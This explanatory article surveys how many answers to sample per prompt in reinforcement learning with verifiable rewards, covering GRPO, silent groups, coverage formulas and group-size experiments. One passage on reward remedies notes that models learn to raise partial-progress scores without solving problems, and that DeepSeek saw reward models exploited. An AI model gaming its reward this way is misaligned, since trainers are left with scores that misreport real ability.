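# Rollout budgets for reinforcement learning from rare successes: how many answers to sample per prompt, and how to divide them

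## Why a hard prompt teaches nothing until one answer succeeds

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. In mathematics or programming, a language model answers each problem several times, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the right ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A well-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The first model it describes, R1-Zero, was trained this way directly after general pre-training, without first imitating worked solutions. During training, its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

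The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no right answer to make more likely, and under the widely used algorithm described below, the failed attempts provide no training signal either.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the training loop as generate, evaluate and update. In each step, the trainer draws a batch of problems, or prompts, and the current model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. A verifier scores every rollout, and the optimiser uses the scores to change the model. The next step starts with the changed model and a new batch.

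The verifier is usually simple. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the common kinds, which either compare the final answer with a known one or run the model's code against tests. Both give a binary reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, so a solution that goes wrong only in its last line gets the same 0 as nonsense.

The group size, n, is the number of rollouts the model produces for one prompt in one step. The rollout budget is the total number of rollouts across all prompts, for either a step or a whole run. For example, 256 prompts with eight rollouts each use a budget of 2,048 per step. The success rate, p, is the probability that a single rollout from the current model earns a reward of 1 on a given prompt. It depends on both the prompt and the model, so it changes as the model trains.

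### From marks to updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that most of the work on rollout budgets takes as its starting point. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict how well an answer will score, and then rewards answers that beat the prediction. GRPO saves the memory and computation of that second network by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

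advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The optimiser applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, making the tokens more likely in future if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In a group of eight answers with two successes, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. Mroueh's closed forms, √((1−p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1−p)) for a failure, give the same values when p is set to the observed share of successes. The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46, so the group's update shifts probability from the wrong answers towards the right ones.

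Now suppose that all eight fail. The mean is 0, so each reward minus the mean is also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then exactly 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward-driven part of the update is therefore zero, because the gradient is a sum of terms that each contain an advantage as a factor. Eight successes give the same result, because the mean is then 1 and every reward equals it.

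Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, use the term silent for a group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. A group with at least one of each is a mixed group, and only mixed groups produce a group-relative gradient. Their paper also proves how strong that gradient is. With k successes among n rollouts, the update for a prompt equals √(k(n−k))/n multiplied by a direction, namely the average gradient of the right answers minus the average gradient of the wrong ones. The multiplier is the same standard deviation that appears in the advantage formula. For a group of eight:

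| Successes | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Multiplier on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

The first success raises the multiplier far more than any later one. It takes the multiplier from 0 to 0.33, and the next three successes together add only 0.17.

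Changing the normalisation does not create a learning signal in a group whose rewards are all equal. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division by the standard deviation, which changes how strongly mixed groups count, but a reward equal to the group mean still has an advantage of zero. *Selective Rollout* (2026) makes the general point that any baseline computed from the group itself gives zero advantage when all the rewards are equal. GRPO's objective often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy. This penalty still applies to such groups, but it contains no information about the problem.

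### Silent at the start, silent at the end

A prompt that the model will eventually master can be silent at both ends of training. Suppose that its success rate begins at 1%. Eight rollouts all fail with probability 0.99 to the eighth power, about 92%, so the prompt contributes to roughly one step in thirteen of those in which it appears. At a success rate of 50% the chance of a silent group is below 1%. Once the model succeeds 99% of the time, the chance is back at 92%, this time because all eight rollouts are right. (In general a group is mixed with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ, the formula behind most calculations of group size.)

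A group of answers gives no training signal when all of them succeed or all of them fail. Both cases waste the same computation, but failure is more harmful because the model has little left to learn from a prompt it has mastered and the most to learn from one on which every answer fails. Until an answer succeeds, the model's success rate on that prompt can rise only through what it learns from other prompts. Cai and colleagues call this region an optimisation dead zone.

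*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) offers some evidence that failed groups are the more harmful kind. Across training checkpoints for two versions of GRPO, it found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a weaker model will fail more problems outright whatever the reason for its weakness.

### Why groups are small

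Bay and Yearick observe that developers usually fix the group size at 8 or 16 before training, "often by convention". *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, or 512 rollouts in total.

*DeepSeekMath* had sampled 64 answers per question a year earlier, but that figure is a poor guide to current practice. It used a learned reward model that gave graded scores, so two wrong answers would seldom get exactly the same score. It also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 for most of its training and 65,536 afterwards. A group of 64 answers at the *DeepSeekMath* limit came to about 65,000 tokens, while a group of 16 at R1-Zero's lower limit came to about 524,000, eight times as many.

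Generating rollouts takes about half or more of the time in a training step, because a language model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it. Gholipour and colleagues explain that every update also changes the model, so the trainer must keep generating new rollouts instead of reusing a fixed set of examples. Their survey cites earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the step. Their own measurements were lower, at 49% on a base workload with fairly short answers and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports between 58% and 71% over the first 20 steps with Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Differences in answer length and hardware would be expected to produce a wide range like this.

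Doubling the group size nearly doubles generation time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four graphics processors and found that generation time was roughly proportional to the number of rollouts, once the batch was large enough to keep the hardware busy. Slow rollouts add further delay if the trainer waits for the full batch. In the Qwen2.5-7B measurements, 99% of the rollouts in a step finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 88.

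### How much of the sampling is wasted

*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed record of how often rollouts contribute no gradient over a whole training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of 17,917 problems with known answers. The run lasted 1,000 iterations, each with 256 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, and took about 1,400 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100 chips. At every iteration they logged the share of prompts whose rollouts all failed, the share whose rollouts all succeeded, and the share of individual rollouts that contributed a non-zero gradient.

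For about the first 70 iterations, roughly one pass through the data, most of the model's answers failed. Groups in which every answer failed peaked near 95% of the batch. At that peak, no more than about 13 of the 256 prompts could have had both successes and failures, and the other 243 or so used more than 1,900 rollouts without affecting the reward-driven update. In the middle of the run, as the model began to solve some prompts and still failed others, the useful share of rollouts could stay above 40%, though it never reached 60% at any point during the run.

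After iteration 600, the share of groups that taught nothing rose again, this time because more groups had only correct answers. These all-success groups climbed to 40% of the batch while all-failure groups hovered around 20%. By iteration 1,000, the useful share had fallen to about 20%, or some 400 of the 2,048 rollouts in a step. These figures don't quite add up, since 40% and 20% would leave 40% of groups mixed, so they are best read as approximate values from different points in training. Still, the useful share clearly fell, and a fifth of the prompts in a typical late batch still produced eight wrong answers each.

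Other measurements give a similar order of magnitude. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of a standard GRPO run on MATH, a set of competition problems, also using groups of eight. Silent groups occurred in 58.8% of the 16,882 training steps and used more than 46 million tokens. The rate rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. The run did not show the near-total failure that Li and colleagues saw at the start of theirs, presumably because the model could already solve more of its training problems. Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent, using the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset rather than training a language model.

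*Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) also reports a late decline. In GRPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the share of mixed groups dropped sharply after a certain point, which the paper attributes to prompts that the model had already learned. The amount of waste therefore depends heavily on how hard the data is for the model, and data that starts out too hard can become too easy during a run under the same settings.

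### Changing the reward or changing the sampling

One remedy is to change the reward so that failed rollouts receive different scores. *DeepSeekMath* tried an earlier version of this, in which a second model scored each reasoning step as well as the final answer. Yu and colleagues instead derive a score for each token from how far the model has drifted from its reference copy. This gives a nonzero gradient even when all eight answers fail, so answers that would have been discarded can be used for training without further sampling.

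A score for partial progress is a proxy for the task, so a model can learn to raise the score without solving the problem. DeepSeek left learned outcome and step reward models out of R1-Zero's reasoning training because it had seen models exploit them this way during large-scale runs.

The other remedy keeps the binary reward and changes the sampling, either by drawing more rollouts for every prompt or by giving some prompts more than others. Yu and colleagues object that larger groups need proportionally more compute, which people short of hardware don't have. Li and colleagues agree that this is a problem when every prompt gets more rollouts, and call 100 per prompt impractical. But they also warn against dropping the prompts that the model fails, since much of the learning comes from turning failures into successes. They prefer to keep the total budget fixed and move rollouts from prompts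 that the model has mastered to prompts that it still fails.

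## Working out how many samples a prompt needs

Whether a budget is split evenly across prompts or given mostly to the hard ones, it requires deciding how many rollouts are enough. With binary rewards, a short calculation gives that number from the success rate p. Finding p is harder, because small success rates take many samples to measure.

### The chance of a mixed group

Rollouts for one prompt in one step come from the same model under the same settings, so they are independent attempts with the same chance of success. Signal coverage, the chance that a group is mixed, is what remains after subtracting the chance that all n succeed and the chance that all n fail:

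signal coverage = 1 − pⁿ − (1−p)ⁿ

| Success rate | n = 8 | n = 32 | n = 128 | n = 512 | Average rollouts until mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 80.6% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 27.5% | 72.4% | 99.4% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 40.1% | 1,000 |

On a hard prompt, pⁿ is negligible, so coverage is almost the same as the chance of at least one success. Model evaluators call this chance pass@k, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a task succeeds. Pass@k rises quickly with group size on easy prompts but stays small on hard ones, and *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) uses this difference to argue against giving every prompt the same number of samples.

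The last column of the table comes from a formula that Li and colleagues prove by looking at the first rollout. If it fails, which has probability 1−p, the wait for a success averages 1/p further rollouts. If it succeeds, the wait for a failure averages 1/(1−p). Weighting the two cases and adding the first rollout gives

average rollouts until mixed = 1/p + 1/(1−p) − 1

The average number of rollouts needed to get a success is a poor guide to group size because the number varies widely. At a success rate of 1%, the average is 100, but half of all searches end within 69 rollouts and about one in twenty takes more than 298. A group of 100 contains both a success and a failure only 63% of the time.

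### Sizing a group

To size a group, choose a target coverage c and solve for n. For a hard prompt, dropping the pⁿ term leaves

n = ln(1−c) / ln(1−p)

For a 90% chance of a mixed group at p = 0.01, this gives 229.1, so the group needs 230 rollouts. (Li and colleagues round down to 229.) The same target takes 45 rollouts at p = 0.05 and 2,302 at p = 0.001. The shortcut gives slightly too few rollouts for prompts of medium difficulty. At p = 0.5 it gives four, but a group of four is mixed only 87.5% of the time, and reaching 90% takes five.

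Each additional rollout helps less than the one before. On a hard prompt, the nth rollout turns a silent group into a mixed one only if the first n−1 all failed and this one succeeds, which has a probability of about p(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹. At p = 0.01, the eighth rollout adds 0.93 percentage points of coverage, the hundredth adds 0.37 and the three-hundredth adds 0.05.

As a rule of thumb, when p is small, a group of 1/p rollouts has about 63% coverage and a group of 3/p has about 95%. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, the first 100 rollouts raise coverage to about 63%, and the next 200 add only about 32 percentage points.

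The same flattening appears across a whole dataset. Bay and Yearick expect 44% of Big-Math groups to be silent at n = 8, 32% at 16, 23% at 32 and 17% at 64. They checked the formula by drawing groups directly from the 64 recorded answers to each problem, and the results matched it to within two percentage points for groups of up to 16.

They describe 11.2% of the problems as giving no training signal at any group size, because the recorded solve rate was exactly 0 or 1. That percentage is probably too high. A problem with no successes in 64 attempts may still have a success rate of 1% or 2%, so a large enough group would sometimes include a success.

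### A mixed group can still give a weak gradient

Coverage measures only whether a group produces any gradient, while Bay and Yearick's group-size law describes how large that gradient is compared with the one unlimited rollouts would give.

The starting point is the multiplier from the previous section, √(k(n−k))/n for k successes in n rollouts. As n grows, the share of successes settles at p and the multiplier settles at √(p(1−p)). In a small group the share is noisy, and noise lowers the average multiplier because the curve bends downwards on both sides of its peak at one half. The shortfall is roughly 1/(8np(1−p)) as a fraction of the limit. Requiring it to be no larger than ε gives the law:

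n ≥ 1 / (8εp(1−p))

For 95% of the large-group gradient, ε is 0.05. The law then gives 10 rollouts at p = 0.5, where the exact answer is 11, and 53 at p = 0.05, where the exact answer is 69. It underestimates for hard prompts because the approximation does not fully count silent groups. The exact requirements are usually higher than those for coverage, especially when the target is strict:

| Success rate | n for 95% coverage | n for 95% of the gradient | n for 99% coverage | n for 99% of the gradient |
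|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 36 | 44 | 144 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 69 | 90 | 273 |

At lower targets the order can reverse. A prompt with p = 0.05 needs 45 rollouts for 90% coverage but only 42 for 90% of the gradient. With eight rollouts, its coverage is 34%, yet it gets 54% of the large-group gradient on average. This happens because a group with one success in eight has a measured success rate of 12.5%, which makes the multiplier 0.33 instead of the large-group value of 0.22. The few mixed groups therefore produce too large a gradient, which partly makes up for the many groups that produce none. Because the average gradient can be fairly high even when most individual steps get nothing from the prompt, coverage is the more useful figure for a prompt that the model rarely solves.

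The law also treats the direction of the update as fixed. This is true of the one-parameter model Bay and Yearick use to derive the law, but in a language model the direction depends on which correct answers were sampled. With only one or two of them, the update may generalize poorly to other correct answers.

### Larger groups do not find successes more cheaply

The figures so far strongly favor large groups on hard prompts, but they compare a group of 128 with a single group of eight, so the larger group uses sixteen times as many rollouts. The comparison is quite different when the total number of rollouts stays the same.

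Suppose a trainer spends 1,000 rollouts on prompts with a success rate of 1%. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10, however the trainer groups the rollouts. The number of mixed groups is the number of groups multiplied by the coverage of each:

| Group size | Number of groups | Expected mixed groups | Successes per mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 125 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| 32 | about 31 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
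| 128 | about 8 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 512 | about 2 | 1.9 | 5.1 |

For the same number of rollouts, small groups give more mixed groups. When groups are small, almost every success is the only one in its group and makes that group mixed, whereas a large group can contain several successes but still counts as only one mixed group. This also holds for prompts with a realistic range of difficulty. Based on Bay and Yearick's shares for Big-Math, 1,000 rollouts would produce about 70 mixed groups at n = 8 and about 13 at n = 64.

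For the same total number of rollouts, larger groups also do not make a success on a given prompt more likely. If the prompt has a 1% success rate, sixteen visits with eight rollouts each have a 72% chance of producing at least one success, the same as one visit with 128, as long as the model does not change between visits. If the model improves between visits, the sixteen small groups do better.

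So if larger groups train a better model with the same total rollout budget, the benefit must come from how the optimiser uses the successes. It may have more failures to compare each success with. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) counts the success–failure pairs in a group of n rollouts with k successes as k(n−k), so a lone success has seven failures to compare with in a group of eight and 127 in a group of 128. For the 1,000 rollouts above, the expected number of pairs rises from about 69 at n = 8 to about 1,260 at n = 128. But the pairs reuse the same ten or so successes, so the information they provide grows by much less than the eighteenfold increase in pairs.

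Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out how much the extra comparisons help. They show that, without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's gradient for a prompt is an average over all pairs of rollouts in the group. They then split the expected squared error of a batch's gradient into three parts, which come from using only a sample of the prompts, using only a sample of answers to each prompt, and using the group's average reward in place of the true success rate.

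With the total number of rollouts fixed, a larger group means fewer prompts, so the first part grows in proportion to n. The second part stays the same, and the third shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Larger groups therefore make the baseline more accurate but the batch less representative. The best size lies between the extremes and depends on the model and data. The next section covers the measured effects.

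Another possible source is the weight that GRPO puts on rare successes. Without division by the standard deviation, a lone success has an advantage of 7/8 in a group of eight and only slightly more, 127/128, in a group of 128. With the division, the advantages are 2.65 and 11.3. Large groups therefore give each rare success much more weight in the update, but a trainer could increase that weight without sampling more rollouts.

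Hard prompts still produce more successes when they get more rollouts, whether those come from a larger total or from prompts that the model always solves. The calculation shows only that putting the same number of rollouts into bigger groups won't produce more right answers.

### Measuring the success rate first

All these formulas need a value for p. The obvious way to estimate it is to have the model answer a sample of training prompts many times before training starts. Li and colleagues generated 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They concluded that eight rollouts suit only prompts with success rates between about 0.1 and 0.9, and that even 32 are too few when the rate is close to 0 or 1. They left out prompts with no successes or no failures, because 256 answers were not enough to estimate how many rollouts those would need.

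A smaller pilot can still describe a dataset as a whole. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 1,024 prompts in the pool for a reinforcement learning run. The model answered correctly 18.4% of the time, and 80.4% of prompts had at least one right answer among the 64. An estimated 53.5% of prompts would have produced a mixed group of eight, with both right and wrong answers.

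These figures also show that putting a dataset's average success rate into the coverage formula overestimates the share of mixed groups. If every prompt had a success rate of 18.4%, about 80% of groups would be mixed. The real figure is far lower because the average combines prompts that the model nearly always solves with prompts that it nearly always fails, and both kinds tend to produce silent groups. The error is always in this direction, so a trainer should calculate coverage for each prompt and then average the results.

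Even an accurate coverage figure does not predict how much a model will learn. Dong and colleagues also tested a copy of the same model that they had first trained to match a stronger model's predictions on the copy's own answers. Its pilot results were almost identical to the original's, with 54.4% of groups mixed. After the same reinforcement learning, the copy averaged 59.2 on eight benchmarks, against 51.9 for the original.

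### What a run of failures shows

For hard prompts, the pilot has to show whether the success rate is zero or just small, because more sampling will never help if it is zero but might well help if it is small.

Sixteen failures in a row barely distinguish p = 0 from p = 0.01. A prompt with p = 0.01 produces sixteen straight failures 85% of the time, so someone who began by thinking the two values equally likely should still give p = 0.01 a 46% chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out that the usual estimate of the standard error doesn't help here, because it becomes zero when every attempt fails and makes the least informative result look perfectly precise.

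A better summary is the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible. *REIN* (2026), a method for training models to recognise when their own answers are unreliable, uses an upper confidence bound for this purpose. After K failures, the standard 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/K), or roughly 3/K:

| Failures in a row | Chance of this if p = 0.01 | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | 17.1% |
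| 64 | 53% | 4.6% |
| 128 | 28% | 2.3% |
| 256 | 7.6% | 1.2% |
| 299 | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 consecutive failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. *REIN* uses 16 rollouts during training as a compromise between label accuracy and compute, and compares the resulting labels with those from 64 rollouts.

In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) directly tested how far to trust a run of failures. They collected 1,000 hard mathematics problems on which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed all 128 attempts. When the same model sampled another 128 answers per problem, it solved 19.0% of the problems at least once. Five sizes of Qwen2.5 were also retested on easier competition problems that each had failed 100 times, and they solved between 11% and 18% of them within 50 new attempts. A language model marked the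 answers, so a few of these successes may be marking errors. But the rates are high enough that a problem clearly should not be considered unsolvable just because 128 attempts have failed.

Small samples can also make a prompt's success rate look too high. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes that the smallest success rate above zero that eight rollouts can show is 1/8. A prompt with p = 0.01 will therefore appear to have a success rate of either zero or at least 12.5%. At a success rate of 12.5%, 18 rollouts would give a 90% chance of a mixed group, but this prompt needs 230.

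Cai and colleagues record how long the first success takes instead of estimating a success rate. For each problem, they sample up to 256 answers, repeat this with three random seeds and average the position of the first right answer. They then sort problems into five levels: Easy (solved on the first attempt), Medium (2 to 8), Hard (9 to 32), Frontier (33 to 256) and Beyond (not solved in 256). The labels are easy to interpret, but when successes are rare, the position of the first one has a standard deviation almost as large as its mean. In any one run, a prompt with a 1% success rate has a 27.5% chance of being solved within 32 attempts and a 7.6% chance of not being solved in 256. Counting every success in the sample would use more of the information.

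Compute limits the size of a pilot. Li and colleagues' 256,000 answers are as many as 125 of their training steps use. Sampling 299 answers for each of the 17,917 problems in their training set would take about 5.4 million rollouts, more than two and a half times as many as the whole 1,000-step run. A pilot is therefore practical for estimating the spread of difficulty from a sample of prompts, but not for classifying every prompt. The estimates also go out of date as the model learns, so some methods estimate p during training instead.

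### The length limit changes the success rate

A pilot measures the right success rate p only if the model answers under the same conditions as in training, including the sampling settings and the limit on answer length. More varied sampling can find correct answers that less varied sampling misses. A rollout that runs out of tokens before giving its answer scores 0, so a pilot that allows 32,000 tokens will overestimate p for a training run that stops at 4,000.

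*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) defines the relative budget, ξ, as the token limit divided by the average number of tokens the starting model needs to reach its first correct solution. If that average is 2,000 tokens, a limit of 1,000 gives ξ = 0.5 and a limit of 3,000 gives ξ = 1.5.

When ξ is far below 1, the model hardly ever finishes a correct solution in time, and the number of rollouts needed for learning grows without bound as ξ approaches zero. Learning is most efficient when ξ is near 1. When ξ is much larger, training remains stable but each round improves the model less.

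Wachi and colleagues tested the theory by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO at several length limits, with the same tasks and number of steps each time. Accuracy was negligible at limits far below the average solution length, rose sharply near ξ = 1 and levelled off beyond about 1.5. So for a prompt whose solutions keep getting cut off, a longer limit may help more than a larger group.

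To make the mathematics manageable, Wachi and colleagues analyse a continuous reward that is higher when the model finishes sooner, and they leave the binary, right-or-wrong reward discussed here as an open problem. They also exclude problems that the starting model would take infinitely long, on average, to solve. Their thresholds may therefore not carry over to binary rewards. The advice about pilots does not depend on these thresholds, because p is the chance of reaching a correct answer before the limit, and a longer limit can only raise the number of solutions that arrive in time.

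## Choosing one group size for a whole run

Most trainers choose one group size before training starts and use it for every prompt in every step. The coverage formulas alone aren't enough to make that choice, because with a fixed budget, larger groups mean fewer prompts or fewer updates, and only training runs can show how much that hurts learning.

### What a larger group displaces

The budget for a run is the product of three numbers:

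total rollouts = prompts per step × group size × number of updates

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search tasks, gives two typical settings. The first is 16 answers to each of 24 problems, or 384 rollouts per step. The second is eight answers to each of 384 problems, or up to 3,072 rollouts per step. A million rollouts would be enough for about 2,600 updates in the first setting and about 326 in the second.

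If the total number of sampled answers stays the same, doubling the group size halves either the number of prompts in each step or the number of updates. Using fewer prompts makes each update less representative of the dataset, while making fewer updates gives the model fewer chances to improve and then sample from its improved version. The experiments below differ in what they hold fixed when they change the group size.

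### Units of cost

Rollouts are the easiest unit to plan with, because a trainer can set their number in advance. But a 500-token answer and a 30,000-token answer each count as one rollout, so methods that make answers longer look more efficient than they are. Some trainers also discard silent groups and sample replacements, in which case counting only the rollouts that reach the optimiser understates how many the model generated.

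*C-GRPO* (2026), which adjusts the group size during training, has a similar gap. Its reported saving of 59.8% covers only training rollouts and leaves out 38,400 answers that the method needs for calibration. Generating those answers took 6.6% of the running time in large batches, but 36–47% in the training-size batches that the released code uses.

A token count reflects answer length, and researchers often convert it into a number of arithmetic operations. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, count 6 × N × T operations for a model with N parameters that processes T tokens: 2NT to run the model forwards and 4NT to compute the gradient. The formula leaves out the computation needed to generate the answers. It also leaves out the time processors spend idle while the last long answer finishes, so methods that use the hardware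 badly look more efficient than they are.

GPU-hours include the idle time, but they depend on the chips and the code, so a result in GPU-hours may not carry over to another laboratory. Comparing runs by GPU-hours can also give a very different result from comparing them by rollouts. *It Takes Two* (Wu, 2025) reports a run that used 12.5% as many rollouts as the run it was compared with, but 21% as much training time.

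Some papers plot progress against the number of updates or training examples instead. Both units make large groups look better than they are, because a prompt counts as one example whether the model answers it 5 or 64 times.

### The IsoCompute experiments

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours to find the best way to divide a rollout budget. In most of their runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check whether the results hold for other models.

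The mathematics problems were sorted by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each one correctly in 16 attempts. The Easy set contains 6,000 problems that the model got right 30% to 60% of the time, and the Hard set contains 5,000 that it got right at most once. Sixteen attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty, so a problem with a true success rate of 10% would be classified as Hard about half the time.

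Group sizes ranged from 8 to 2,048 and prompts per step from 32 to 1,024. Hardware limits capped each step at 65,536 rollouts on the Easy set. The cap on the Hard set was 16,384, to leave room for more updates. With 32 prompts per step, these caps allow groups of up to 2,048 on Easy problems but only 512 on Hard ones.

For each group size, Cheng and colleagues plotted the model's average success rate on 300 held-out problems against the number of rollouts used, and fitted a smooth curve to the plot. The best group size for a given budget was the one with the highest curve at that budget.

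With 32 prompts per step, small groups improved fastest at first and then levelled off. Larger groups started more slowly but kept improving for longer, so the best group size rose with the budget. Plotted against budget on logarithmic axes, the best group size follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that climbs steadily over a wide range and then flattens. On the Easy set, the best group size levelled off at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On the Hard set, it levelled off earlier, and groups of 512 ended with a lower average success rate than smaller ones.

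Cheng and colleagues argue that some limit is inevitable when the model and the problems stay the same. More rollouts make the gradient for a problem more accurate, but at some point a shortage of new problems holds the model back more than noise does. They tested this by shrinking the Easy dataset. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving as groups grew to 512. With 500 problems, the best size was 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting and worse results on held-out problems.

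The rising trend seems fairly robust. Counting tokens instead of rollouts barely changed it, and it also appeared with two other training algorithms. The best size is much less stable. Groups larger than eight also worked best at high budgets for the Qwen3 and Llama models, but on easy problems both models' performance levelled off or got worse at 128. These results therefore don't support 512 as a general recommendation.

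Group size also mattered more on the Easy set than on the Hard set. Changing it moved the held-out result by 9.2% on the Easy set and 3.1% on the Hard set, while changing the number of prompts per step moved the result by 1.9% and 2.2%, respectively. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the group size first, then the smallest number of prompts that keeps training stable, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

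### Solving more problems or solving them more reliably

The best group size was smaller on the Hard set than on the Easy set, even though the coverage formula gives larger groups when successes are rare. Cheng and colleagues explain that large groups use much of the budget on prompts that stay unsolved. Smaller groups allow more updates, which improve performance on prompts the model already sometimes solves. The Easy and Hard runs also used different regularisation, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

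The best group size depends on what the trainer wants to improve. Besides average success, Cheng and colleagues measured best@4, also called pass@4, and worst@4, the share of problems where all four answers were right. On the Hard set, the best group size was larger for best@4 than for worst@4. On the Easy set the order reversed, because even small groups contained a right answer and extra rollouts mostly made the model more consistent.

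A made-up example shows how best@4 and average success can point in opposite directions. Take two models and 100 hard problems:

| Model | Problems it can solve | Success rate on those | Average success | best@4 | worst@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 9.0% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| B | 30 | 25% | 7.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% |

Model B can solve three times as many problems as Model A, but its average is lower because it solves them unreliably. Training with large groups on the Hard set produced a model more like B. A is better if only one answer will be sampled per question, but B may be the better starting point for further training because more of its problems can produce mixed groups.

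The trade-off was clearest on extremely hard problems, which the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts at each. Larger groups kept raising best@4, while worst@4 peaked at a group size of 64 and could fall at 256. In a separate comparison on problems of this kind, groups of 64 still beat groups of eight once the budget was large enough. So even on these problems, the results favour a middling group size for average success and a larger one for coverage, rather than very small groups.

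Training only on such problems made the model much worse at easier ones. Replacing half the set with easy problems largely prevented this but slightly reduced performance on the hard ones.

### Interference between prompts

If a model had only one problem to learn, theory would favour more updates over larger groups. Cheng and colleagues work through this case by treating each possible answer as a separate option with its own adjustable score. After t updates with n rollouts each, the gap between the model's performance and the best possible is of order

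A/(nt) + B/t

where A reflects the noise in the gradient and B is much smaller. For a fixed number of rollouts C = nt, this equals (A + Bn)/C, which is lowest when n is as small as possible.

Their experiments showed the opposite, and they attribute the difference to interference. All problems share one set of parameters, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. To look for this, they compared groups of 8 and 128 after the same total number of rollouts. Every problem in the Easy set started with a success rate of at least 30%, but some ended training near zero. With groups of 8, problems tended to finish either nearly always solved or nearly never solved, while groups of 128 gave a more even spread. On the Hard set, groups of 128 left fewer problems at zero, while groups of 8 made large gains on a subset of problems.

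The coverage formula suggests one way this could happen. In a step with 32 prompts, each with a 3% success rate, groups of eight produce about seven mixed groups, and those seven determine the whole update. With groups of 128, about 31 of the 32 prompts contribute. Small groups also make it harder to recover from interference. If updates for other problems lower a prompt's success rate from 40% to 3%, a group of eight will give it a corrective gradient on only about one visit in five.

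The evidence for interference is indirect, though. For the same number of rollouts, the runs with groups of eight had made 16 times as many updates, and more updates alone could drive success rates towards 0 or 1. A direct test would measure how often the gradient for one prompt lowers the success rate on another.

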